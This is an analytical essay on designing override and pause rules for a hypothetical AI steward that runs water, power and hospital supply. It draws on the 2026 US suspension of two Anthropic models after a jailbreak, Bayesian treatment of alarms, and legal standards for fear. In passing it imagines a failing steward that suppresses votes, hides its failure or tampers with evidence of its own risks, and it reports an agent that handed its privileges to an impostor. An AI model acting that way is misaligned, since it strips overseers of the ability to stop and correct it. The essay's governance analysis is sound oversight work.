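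The two sides disagree about the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat it did not describe. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The models stayed up past the deadline. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script checking his access every minute or so, recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it ended at 9:59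 p.m.

Officials blamed Anthropic for the controls. One told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter's stated concern was where the models might end up. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

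Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

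Whether the officials' alarm was fitting depends largely on what the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to it. Officials, however, told Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

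The published evidence mostly supports the narrower description. But much of it comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. The government did not publish its own tests. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that government testers had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate and asked for more. Even if the alarm was out of proportion to this jailbreak, it may have been warranted for officials who had heard from Amazon and at least five other companies between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

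Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The suspension lasted less than three weeks. It disrupted customers and embarrassed the company, but Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and nobody's water supply depended on the two suspended models.

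Officials feared that hackers or foreign governments might misuse the models, and nobody accused the models of acting against their instructions. The company argued against the stop, but the models did nothing to resist it. Because the episode didn't involve a failing steward, it can't show whether people would recognize a steward's failure, or whether a steward would let them act on it.

The episode does show how much the response to an alarm can depend on who is accused. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, but the controls applied only to Anthropic, with which the administration had been quarrelling for months. Officials had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign telecommunications firm's access to Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking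 told Axios that if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". On that account, officials were responding to the company's manner as well as to the danger. A more tactful AI steward might therefore persuade officials not to stop it even when they should.

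## How much evidence does an urgent demand for override carry?

In June 2026, US officials had to decide how seriously to take Amazon's alarm before anyone had checked it thoroughly. A council has the same problem when a crowd wants the steward stopped tonight. Before it knows whether the crowd is right, the council can ask how much more often such crowds form when the steward is failing than when it is working well. It can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to update its estimate of the danger.

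### An alarm tonight and a vote next month

The numbers in this example are imaginary. Suppose that in any month there is a 2% chance that the steward is failing. Mass alarm breaks out 60% of the time when the steward is failing (the hit rate) and 6% of the time when it is healthy (the false-alarm rate). Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 10.

In 1,000 months, the steward would be failing in 20 and healthy in 980. Residents would become alarmed in 12 of the failing months and about 59 of the healthy ones. In a month of mass alarm, the chance that the steward is failing is therefore 12 in 71, or about 17%. Bayes' rule gets there faster:

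*odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The odds of failure start at 2 to 98. Alarm multiplies them by 10, giving odds of 20 to 98, or a chance of about 17%.

Now suppose the region waits thirty days, and a calm majority then demands an override in 70% of failures and 2% of healthy periods. The likelihood ratio is 35, so such a demand raises the chance of failure from 2% to about 42%.

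The starting chance matters as much as the ratio. Doctors use the same rule to interpret tests, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives an example in which a ratio of 10 raises a 40% suspicion to about 85%. If stewards failed in only one month in a thousand, the same ratio would raise the chance of failure to 1%. A low starting chance also explains why, in the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, most of the patients nurses were most worried about did not go to intensive care, even though the ratio was about 40.

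In the imaginary region, alarm on the first night raises the estimated chance of failure from that morning's 2% to 17%. A defender of a filter is right that the later demand, the day-thirty vote, is more reliable, but nobody has that vote on the first night. The council can only choose between acting on a 17% chance and acting as though it were still 2%.

A month without mass alarm is also evidence, and it lowers the chance of failure to about 0.9%. If alarm breaks out but no calm majority demands an override on day thirty, the chance is about 6%, assuming that alarm doesn't itself make the later demand more or less likely. That is far below 17% but still three times the starting figure.

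### Ignoring urgency and counting it against people

A region that defers every urgent demand until day thirty acts as though the likelihood ratio were 1. That would mean alarm is equally common whether the steward is failing or healthy, so the chance of failure would stay at 2% however many people filled the square.

An urgency discount can rest on the weaker assumption that urgent demands are evidence of failure, but not as good as calm ones. Likelihood ratios multiply, so it is natural to compare their logarithms. The logarithm of 10, the ratio for an urgent demand, is about 65% of the logarithm of 35, the ratio for a calm one, so a region might count an urgent demand as about two-thirds of a calm one. Even this discount is premature, because residents who make calm demands on day thirty also have a month of news to go on. A fairer comparison would use calm demands from the first night.

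Counting urgency against a demand is a much bolder policy. The region would trust the steward more after an outbreak of alarm than before, which makes sense only if alarm is more common when the steward is healthy than when it is failing, so that the ratio is below 1. A failing steward might soothe residents so well that alarm broke out in only 3% of failures, while a healthy one, like Conitzer's humans with their antifungal, frightened people in 6% of months by doing strange but useful things. The ratio would then be 0.5, and an outbreak of alarm would lower the estimated chance of failure from 2% to 1%.

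A defender of such a rule has to give evidence that stewards and residents behave this way. Pointing out that most alarms are false isn't enough, because in the original example five out of six are false and an alarm is still good evidence of failure.

The charter's requirement of a two-thirds majority for an urgent stop need not depend on any of this. A region could adopt it because hasty stops do more damage than planned ones, or to discourage people from faking alarm.

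### A million frightened people

The 60% hit rate applies to outbreaks of mass alarm, not to individual residents. Treating each frightened resident as an independent signal gives absurd results. Suppose one resident's fear is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The combined ratio for a hundred independent residents would be about 13,800, enough to raise a 2% chance above 99%.

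People who hear the same rumor are not independent sources. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth fewer independent ones, and that the upper limit on that number tends to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, *n* equally good sources whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation *ρ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources. If the correlation is 0.1, twenty engineers are worth about seven independent sources, and a million residents are worth about ten.

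Imitation can produce this kind of dependence even if everyone reasons perfectly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how with a simple model. Applied to our case, the steward is at first equally likely to be failing or healthy, and each resident has a private clue that is right, say, 70% of the time. Residents speak one at a time, and each hears what earlier speakers said but doesn't learn their clues.

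1. Ann's clue points to failure, so she calls for a stop.
2. Bob can infer Ann's clue from her call. If his own clue agrees, he joins her. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he joins her.
3. Carol knows that Ann's clue pointed to failure and that Bob's probably did too. She calls for a stop even if her own clue is reassuring.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have joined in whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her call. He is in the position she was in and joins in as well, as does everyone after him.

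Economists call this an information cascade. In the model, a crowd that forms this way is right about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than Ann alone. A unanimous call from a million people has a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 2.3 for Ann's call. If residents could see one another's clues, the crowd would eventually settle on the right answer. Cascades are fragile because so little information supports them, so one public test of the reservoir might change the whole crowd's mind.

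Real people copy less than the model predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a review of many experiments in which participants relied on their own information more often than was good for them. A crowd's actions should therefore carry more independent evidence than the model predicts. But when participants in one new experiment acted four at a time, they misread their predecessors so badly that they would have done much better by ignoring them.

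For the council, imitation matters mainly because it changes how often mass alarm occurs. Suppose it turns small scares into large ones, so that mass alarm occurs in 80% of failures and 20% of healthy months. Alarm now accompanies more failures, but the ratio between these rates drops to 4, and the chance of failure after an alarm is only about 8%.

People also copy one another's calm. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention patients who turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them. So a million calm votes on day thirty may reflect as few independent judgments as a million frightened votes on the first night.

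### When the failure stops the vote

The 42% figure holds only if a failing steward does not interfere with the later vote. Suppose it prevents half of the calm demands that would have followed its failures, without anyone noticing, perhaps by keeping news of the blackout from other districts or by changing residents' minds. Calm demands then follow only 35% of failures. The ratio falls from 35 to 17.5, and the chance of failure given such a demand falls from 42% to about 26%. A vote to leave the steward alone also becomes less reassuring, since it leaves a 1.3% chance of failure instead of 0.6%. If the steward prevented more than five in seven of these demands, the alarm on the first night would be stronger evidence of failure than a calm demand.

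The result changes if everyone can see that the vote didn't take place. Suppose the ballots never arrive in 50% of failures and 1% of healthy periods. A missing vote is then 50 times as likely during a failure as in a healthy period. It raises the chance of failure to about even, which makes it stronger evidence than the calm demand in the original example. A charter that counted a missing vote as a vote for no change would treat evidence of failure as support for leaving things as they are.

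### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence a region needs depends on what it plans to do. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) considers an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing uses 100 calories and avoids a loss of 10,000, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%, even though 99 in 100 flights may then be false alarms. At a 17% chance of failure, pausing the steward is worthwhile if the loss it averts is more than about five times the loss it causes, or about six times if a pause causes just as much loss when the steward is failing. Without the alarm, the averted loss would have to be about fifty times as large as the loss from pausing. Dissolving the steward causes far more loss than a pause and is harder to undo, so the same 17% chance could justify a pause but fall far short of justifying dissolution. Anthropic gives its Claude models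 a similarly asymmetric rule, which is to be warier of unverified instructions to loosen their behavior than of unverified instructions to be more cautious.

### Faked alarm and hidden alarm

The best argument for making urgent demands harder to issue is that if an outbreak of alarm can stop the steward, anyone who wants it stopped has a reason to fake one. This argument has little to do with how fear affects people's thinking.

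Regulators already face the risk of faked public concern. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board rejected a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 emails against it through the platform of one company, CiviClick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The board normally gets a handful of comments on a proposal. When its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick advertises AI tools for such campaigns, but its chief executive said that AI had not written these emails and that the three people might have forgotten. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake.

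Faked alarm also makes honest alarm less informative. If fakes raise the false-alarm rate in the imaginary region from 6% to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 3, and the chance of failure after an alarm falls from 17% to about 6%. People may also stop responding to real warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* estimates that expected deaths rise by 12% to 29% when the share of tornado warnings that are false rises by one standard deviation. A penalty that deterred faking could therefore protect people whose alarm is genuine.

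But a penalty also discourages people from raising real alarms. Many American cities have ordinances that penalize landlords when the police respond to a property too often, for example three times in six months. Landlords may then evict the tenant or tell her not to call. In *Silenced*, Golestani (2022) used a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. After cities adopted these ordinances, assault victims were 13% less likely to report an attack in their own home, though the survey showed no fall in the number of victims. Reporting of crimes not tied to a property did not change. In California, domestic-violence calls fell by about 12%.

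Golestani also found more killings by intimate partners, but *Nuisance Ordinances and Domestic Violence* (2024) found no such rise in Ohio cities, and if anything a fall. The evidence that victims call less is therefore stronger than the evidence that more of them die. Unlike a fine for lying, the ordinances penalize frequent calls even when every call is true.

Penalties don't have to be formal. Fear of criticism already keeps some nurses silent, and *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which nurses also looked for further justification before calling about subtle changes. If engineers did the same, the region would still get the alarms that matched an obvious reading on a screen, but it would lose those that nobody could yet explain.

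American tornado forecasters changed their behavior after mere criticism. In 2011, after a year of terrible tornadoes, the National Weather Service came under pressure to issue fewer false warnings. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that false alarms declined, but the share of tornadoes with a warning also fell, from about 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016. Forecasters wanted more evidence before they issued a warning, but had become no better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. Shorter standard warnings explain part of the drop, and most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not faced the same pressure, hardly changed. The problem has lasted. IDA, a research organization that works for the US government, found that the service had met its false-alarm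 goal in nine of the last 12 years but kept missing its goals for detecting tornadoes and warning people early enough.

The imaginary region could face the same trade. In the last two rows of this table, a penalty silences half of all honest alarms.

| | Alarm when failing | Alarm when healthy | Likelihood ratio | Chance of failure after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes, no penalty | 60% | 6% | 10 | 17% |
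| Fakes, no penalty | 60% | 20% | 3 | 6% |
| A penalty that stops every fake | 30% | 3% | 10 | 17% |
| A penalty that stops no fakes | 30% | 17% | 1.8 | 3% |

A penalty that stops every faked alarm makes alarms as trustworthy as they were before the faking began, but the region now hears one in only 30% of failures. If the region pauses the steward at every alarm, over 1,000 months the penalty prevents about 167 needless pauses but causes the region to miss six more failures. The penalty is worth having only if a missed failure does less harm than about 28 needless pauses. That may be true of a steward that schedules buses, but probably not of one that supplies hospitals.

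A penalty that stops no fake demands is worse than no penalty. This is a real danger, because a well-funded campaign can treat a fine as a business expense, while an honest engineer may be risking her job.

People can fake reassurance as well. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports the state attorney general's finding that a "substantial share" of the public comments on a proposed air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data center, raised concerns. One Albuquerque resident wrote that someone had submitted comments supporting the project under her name without her knowledge. Supporters of a failing steward could fake calm approval in the same way before the day-thirty vote, and a penalty on urgent demands would not stop them.

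## How can an override rule test fear without penalizing it?

Regional officials who want fewer false alarms without silencing honest engineers could study how courts treat frightened people. Judges and juries often decide whether a person's fear justified refusing, fleeing or hitting someone, and they don't require the person to have been calm.

### A patient who feared needles

In February 1997, a woman of about 23, whom the English courts called Miss MB, was about to give birth to a baby lying feet first. Her doctor put the risk to the baby at 50% and saw little physical danger to her. She wanted a caesarean and signed consent forms for one, but she was terrified of needles, so the hospital offered to anaesthetize her through a mask. She got onto the operating table but pushed the mask away when she saw it.

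The hospital asked for a court order at 9:25, and a judge granted it at 9:55. Three Court of Appeal judges heard the patient's lawyer from 11 p.m. until about 1 a.m. and upheld the order. They gave their reasons five weeks later in *Re MB* (1997).

In English law, a competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason, rational or irrational, or for none, even if she will die as a result. Courts presume that every adult is competent unless someone shows that she cannot take in the relevant information or cannot weigh it to reach a choice. University Hospital Southampton's *needle phobia*, a legal note, describes a case in which the judges held that fear of an operation may be a rational reason to refuse it, but that fear may also paralyse the will and destroy the capacity to decide. The note explains that panic and indecision may be symptoms of incapacity but do not by themselves amount to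 it.

A psychiatrist had found that Miss MB understood the operation and wanted it, but that when she panicked "her fear dominated all". The judges agreed that her phobia had temporarily disabled her, according to *Appeal court rules against compulsory caesarean sections*, a news report on the ruling. The next morning she signed another form, cooperated fully and had a healthy boy.

Judges who apply this test in minutes may mistake a choice that shocks them for an inability to choose. The Court of Appeal discusses a 1996 case in which an obstetrician said a woman needed a caesarean within the hour. The woman had had one before and said she would rather die than have another. The obstetrician thought her fully competent, and there was no time to find a psychiatrist. The judge, who had only "the scantiest information", ruled that a woman in labor who seemed to accept her own death could not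 be weighing things properly. The appeal judges doubted that the evidence supported this. A court can also make the opposite mistake and treat panic as a decision. If the judges had done that with Miss MB, she might have lost a baby she was trying to save.

A council can't have a psychiatrist examine everyone in a crowded square, and a resident's right to refuse a needle is stronger than any right to switch off her neighbors' water. But the council could adopt the same presumption, that frightened people are competent until someone shows otherwise. A thirty-day filter in effect treats everyone in a hurry as incompetent. The council could also set a time limit, as the judge did in authorizing treatment for only two days.

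### Well-founded fear

The international definition of a refugee requires a "well-founded fear" of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. The leading US ruling on that phrase is the Supreme Court's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). It concerned a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been imprisoned and tortured for his politics, and who expected the same if she went home. An immigration judge had denied her asylum because she had not shown that persecution was more likely than not.

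The Supreme Court held that he had used the wrong test, because a fear can be well founded when the chance of harm is below 50%. It quoted the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen, who imagined a country that kills every tenth man or sends him to a labor camp. Anyone who escaped would plainly have a well-founded fear of returning.

Immigration officials and judges apply the test, often years after the applicant fled, by considering whether the applicant is afraid and whether the facts support the fear. Applicants who escaped without documents may have excellent reasons for their fear but be unable to prove them. Officials may also disagree about how much danger is enough. *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca*, a law review comment, points out that the court did not definitively define "well-founded fear." If officials took the requirement of fear literally, they would have to reject someone who faced the same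 danger without being afraid. An override rule should drop that requirement, because an engineer who reads the fuel gauge calmly deserves the same hearing as one who is shaking.

The government had argued that it made no sense to set a lower standard for asylum than for the alternative, because asylum brings greater benefits. The court answered that a well-founded fear only makes a person eligible for asylum, which the attorney general may still refuse, whereas someone who shows that persecution is more likely than not has a right not to be sent back. A region could similarly let weaker evidence justify a pause and require stronger evidence to dissolve the steward. In the imaginary region, an alarm raised the chance of failure to 17%. Failure would still be unlikely, but residents would have more reason to fear than the people in Grahl-Madsen's example.

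### Fear in self-defense

Someone under attack has no time to ask a court. In most American states, she may use force if she reasonably believes it necessary to stop an imminent unlawful attack. If prosecutors charge her, a jury later judges her belief by what she knew at the time, so a reasonable mistake can still excuse her. Her fear must therefore be warranted by what she knew, but it need not be fitting, because the danger may not have been real. She also need not have been calm. In 1921, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife". English criminal law accepts even an unreasonable belief if the person honestly held it, although the force must be reasonable given the danger the person believed in.

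Jurors can misjudge whether a fear is reasonable when they share the defendant's prejudices. In 1984 Bernhard Goetz, a white man, shot four Black teenagers on the New York subway after one of them asked him for five dollars. New York's highest court ruled that his fear had to be objectively reasonable, not just sincere. The jury acquitted him of attempted murder, and critics suspected that the jurors had found his fear reasonable because they shared it. A panel of residents could make the same mistake about a steward whose actions merely look sinister. A late verdict also cannot bring back anyone who died, so it matters that people can undo the first response to a frightened demand.

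American workplace law applies a similar test to a milder response. Perez cites a 1980 Supreme Court case that recognized an employee's right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him. But his refusal doesn't necessarily shut down the machine. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. It required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one.

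### Four questions about stopping a machine

Perez argues that a stop button is of little use until an institution settles four questions: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. His answers differ widely across three older technologies.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What can people stop?** | The whole machine, at once | The plant, but only in a set order | One train, with effects on the trains around it |
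| **Who may stop it?** | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Drivers and controllers; passengers can raise the alarm |
| **On what evidence?** | A danger that anyone can see | Readings that cross limits set in advance | Different signals for passengers, drivers and controllers |
| **Whose knowledge counts?** | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' as well as staff's |

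A steward that runs water, power and hospital supply would resemble the plant and the railway more than the escalator, which favors expert operators. But experts can explain away an alarm. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, signaled high pressure. The staff attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensed water, but a toxic chemical was causing it, and four workers died.

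Laws about AI offer few answers to copy. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a "safe state", but gives no public authority the power to press it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also argues that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to monitor AI agents and intervene when needed. In the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, the company and the government disagreed about what evidence was enough and whose judgment should prevail.

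### The emergency cord

Passengers on British trains can pull the emergency alarm without asking anyone, and risk a fine only if they had no reasonable cause. In 1933 the handle carried the instruction "to stop train pull handle" and a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use.

Pulling the passenger alarm no longer always stops the train. On current carriages, Perez explains, the brakes apply if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. The passenger has the right to raise the alarm immediately, but the driver, who knows more about the line, chooses the response. Martha's Rule likewise gives worried families the right to a review but doesn't entitle them to a treatment.

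But people have to know that someone has heard them. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, but the doors stayed shut and nobody told them that staff had received it. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Investigators found that fear had spread because passengers saw little or no response. The same thing happened at Clapham Common in 2023, when about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out. A council that met an urgent demand with thirty days of silence could create the panic it was trying to avoid.

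Some people do abuse the alarm. The train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Offenders face fines, but the alarm remains within everyone's reach.

### A pause tonight and a decision later

The region could combine these ideas in a two-speed rule. The numbers here are only illustrative.

1. Any two engineers on duty, or 1% of the residents of a district, can order a pause. They must give their names and say what they have noticed, but they don't have to be calm or know the cause.
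2. Within an hour, human operators take over the services concerned, and the steward makes no further changes to them. The pause ends after three days unless the review panel extends it.
3. An independent panel starts work immediately. It can end the pause early, or extend it if specific facts make a serious failure a real possibility, even one well below 50%.
4. If the panel extends the pause, it publishes conditions for resumption. Someone other than the steward must find the cause, or rule out a failure, and test any repair. After forty days, the pause ends anyway unless residents vote to continue it.
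5. Only two majority votes held thirty days apart can dissolve the steward.
6. People who knowingly raise a false alarm face a penalty, but people who are honestly mistaken do not.

The people who raised the alarm have three days to persuade the panel with evidence, or the steward resumes. If they succeed, the burden shifts, and the steward stays paused until others have shown that it is safe. American regulators did much the same with the Boeing 737 MAX. They set no date for its return, and airlines could fly each plane again only after making specified corrections. Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that has not become law, would set neither a time limit nor terms for resumption. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

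The rule also separates the ability to stop from the decision to stay stopped. Barnett and Scher (2025) draw this distinction for AI development as a whole in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They also favor using it for a long halt, but they think even people who don't favor one should want the switch.

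On the night of the blackout, a pause that only froze the steward would leave the city dark. Perez makes this point with an imaginary AI that diverts power from a country's desalination plants, which would stay down for days after the AI was switched off. The region's operators would therefore have to take over the controls. With nine hours of fuel left at the hospital, they would probably restore its electricity first and keep the water valves shut until someone had tested the reservoir. If they suspected a fault in the grid, they might leave the power off and send a fuel truck instead.

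The engineer who sees the gauge falling gets her pause whether the steward has broken down or is harmlessly cutting the supply for two hours, because she has the same evidence in both cases. The resident who is still terrified after independent tests have confirmed the steward's explanation can sign a petition too. But once the panel has examined those tests and ended a pause, residents should need new evidence to order another on the same grounds. The region then tests for panic by checking whether people respond to evidence once it is available, so it doesn't have to judge anyone by how frightened they look on the first night.

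The neighboring town should be able to demand an urgent review as well, for example if the pause threatens its hospital. If the region gives the steward emergency powers at the request of the town's residents, those powers should also expire after three days unless the panel finds specific facts that justify them.

### Repeated pauses and false alarms

The steward's opponents might order one pause after another. At the alarm rates imagined earlier for the region, mass alarm would break out less than once a year, so three-day pauses would total two or three days a year. If faked alarms raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, they would total about a week a year. Alarms raised by engineers would add to both figures.

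Even temporary stops can do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, so the government issued a second order that did the same thing. An appeals court held that this did not violate the ruling, which covered only the first order. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The region's requirement of new evidence must therefore apply to the grounds for a pause, not just to each order.

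The drawback of that requirement is that if a steward hides its failure well, there may be nothing new to find after the first review. Residents would then have to rely on the slow votes, as they would under the strict filter.

Organized false alarms are harder to prevent, because a thief or a hostile government might want a three-day pause in order to attack the water system while tired people are running it by hand. The panel can end a pause within hours if it finds that the names on a petition are fake, but that check would not catch two real engineers who had been bribed to sign.

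The region also has to verify orders without relying on the steward. Perez recounts that an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. He proposes that checking and carrying out a stop should not depend on the system being stopped. Otherwise an impostor could stop the steward, or the steward could decide that a genuine order was fake.

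### Services that cannot safely stop

On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed, but nobody made sure that the train would stay in place with the engine off. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

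Stopping a steward could do similar harm if it was keeping something else safe without anyone noticing. Chemical plants reduce this kind of risk by fixing the order of shutdown in advance and training operators to follow it. When American regulators grounded the 737 MAX, they let planes already in the air finish their flights. The region would need a rehearsed plan like this for each service. Ventilators would keep running throughout, and operators would take over the pumps before the steward gave up control of them.

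Perez suggests requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when an AI is interrupted, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorize payments or keep water flowing. This would be expensive, because the region would have to pay people to practice work that the steward normally does better. The practice would also slow the loss of human skill that makes a steward harder to stop each year.

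Some services may be too complicated for people to run even for three days. The region could then leave the steward running but require human approval for each new change. If even that is too slow to be safe, the region can't pause the steward for that service, and residents have something like Yudkowsky's Sovereign, whether or not they agreed to one.

### Reviewers who depend on the steward

A panel adds little if it only asks the steward what happened and reports the answer. Perez compares AI with aviation, where airlines depend on manufacturers but have their own maintenance departments and flight data, and independent investigators examine accidents. A business that uses an AI model, by contrast, usually can't inspect it and has to rely on what the developer tells it.

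Stronger AI could make this worse. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research used to assess their own risks while being able to obscure the evidence, so it recommends very high standards of evidence. Perez replies that high standards don't help much if the system can tamper with the evidence, and he recommends keeping essential records where the system cannot reach them.

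The region's panel would therefore need its own pressure gauges, its own water tests and a copy of the steward's logs that the steward cannot alter. It would also need a rule for missing information. On old railways, a driver who ran over a small explosive charge on the track had to stop, and the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required him to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The panel could likewise extend a pause whenever the steward's records fail to arrive. If the cause turned out to be a storm, the panel would only have prolonged a pause that people can end at any time.

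None of this lets the panel follow reasoning that is beyond human understanding. The panel can check whether the reservoir is poisoned, but it may not be able to verify a claim that the blackout prevented a riot that would have happened next spring. Its members would also spend three days with a system that may be better at persuasion than any human. The region could have one group question the steward and another decide from the physical evidence, though the second group would miss some of what a truthful steward could explain.

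### When thirty days works better

The strict filter would drop the charter's two-thirds route and require two votes, held thirty days apart, for every demand. The two rules give different results in most of these cases.

| | Two-speed rule | Strict thirty-day filter |
|---|---|---|
| **The steward has broken down, and the hospital has nine hours of fuel** | Operators can restore power that night | The fuel runs out weeks before the second vote |
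| **The steward is isolating a poisoned reservoir** | Operators might reopen the valves by mistake | Nobody interferes with the steward |
| **The steward cuts training for human operators by 1% a month** | No pause, unless someone notices and raises the alarm | No override, unless someone notices and wins two votes |
| **Opponents organize a false alarm every few months** | Up to three days of disruption each time, until the panel recognizes the pattern | No disruption, unless they win two votes |

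The strict filter works better if the steward is usually right when it looks most alarming. Without it, residents might keep interrupting the treatment that was saving them, like the ants in Conitzer's story. A three-day interruption could ruin a response to an epidemic. The filter also protects neighboring regions whose own stewards have planned around this one.

The thirty-day rule is also simpler. Anyone can check whether thirty days have passed, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a failure is a real possibility, as immigration judges do about well-founded fear. The rule also needs no panel, which the steward could mislead or a political faction could pack.

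The filter's best advantage is democratic, because under the two-speed rule 1% of a district can interrupt a service that everyone else wants. One passenger can stop a whole train, but usually only for minutes. Three days of running a hospital on its backup plan is a lot for a small minority to impose, and a region might reasonably require more signatures or shorten the pause.

The region could choose a different rule for each service. A strict filter may be good enough for bus timetables, because a later vote can undo most of the harm a bad timetable does in a month. Hospital power needs the faster rule, since patients could die on the first night and people can run generators without the steward. But if a service can fail overnight and only the steward can run it, neither rule will protect residents until the region has trained people to take over.
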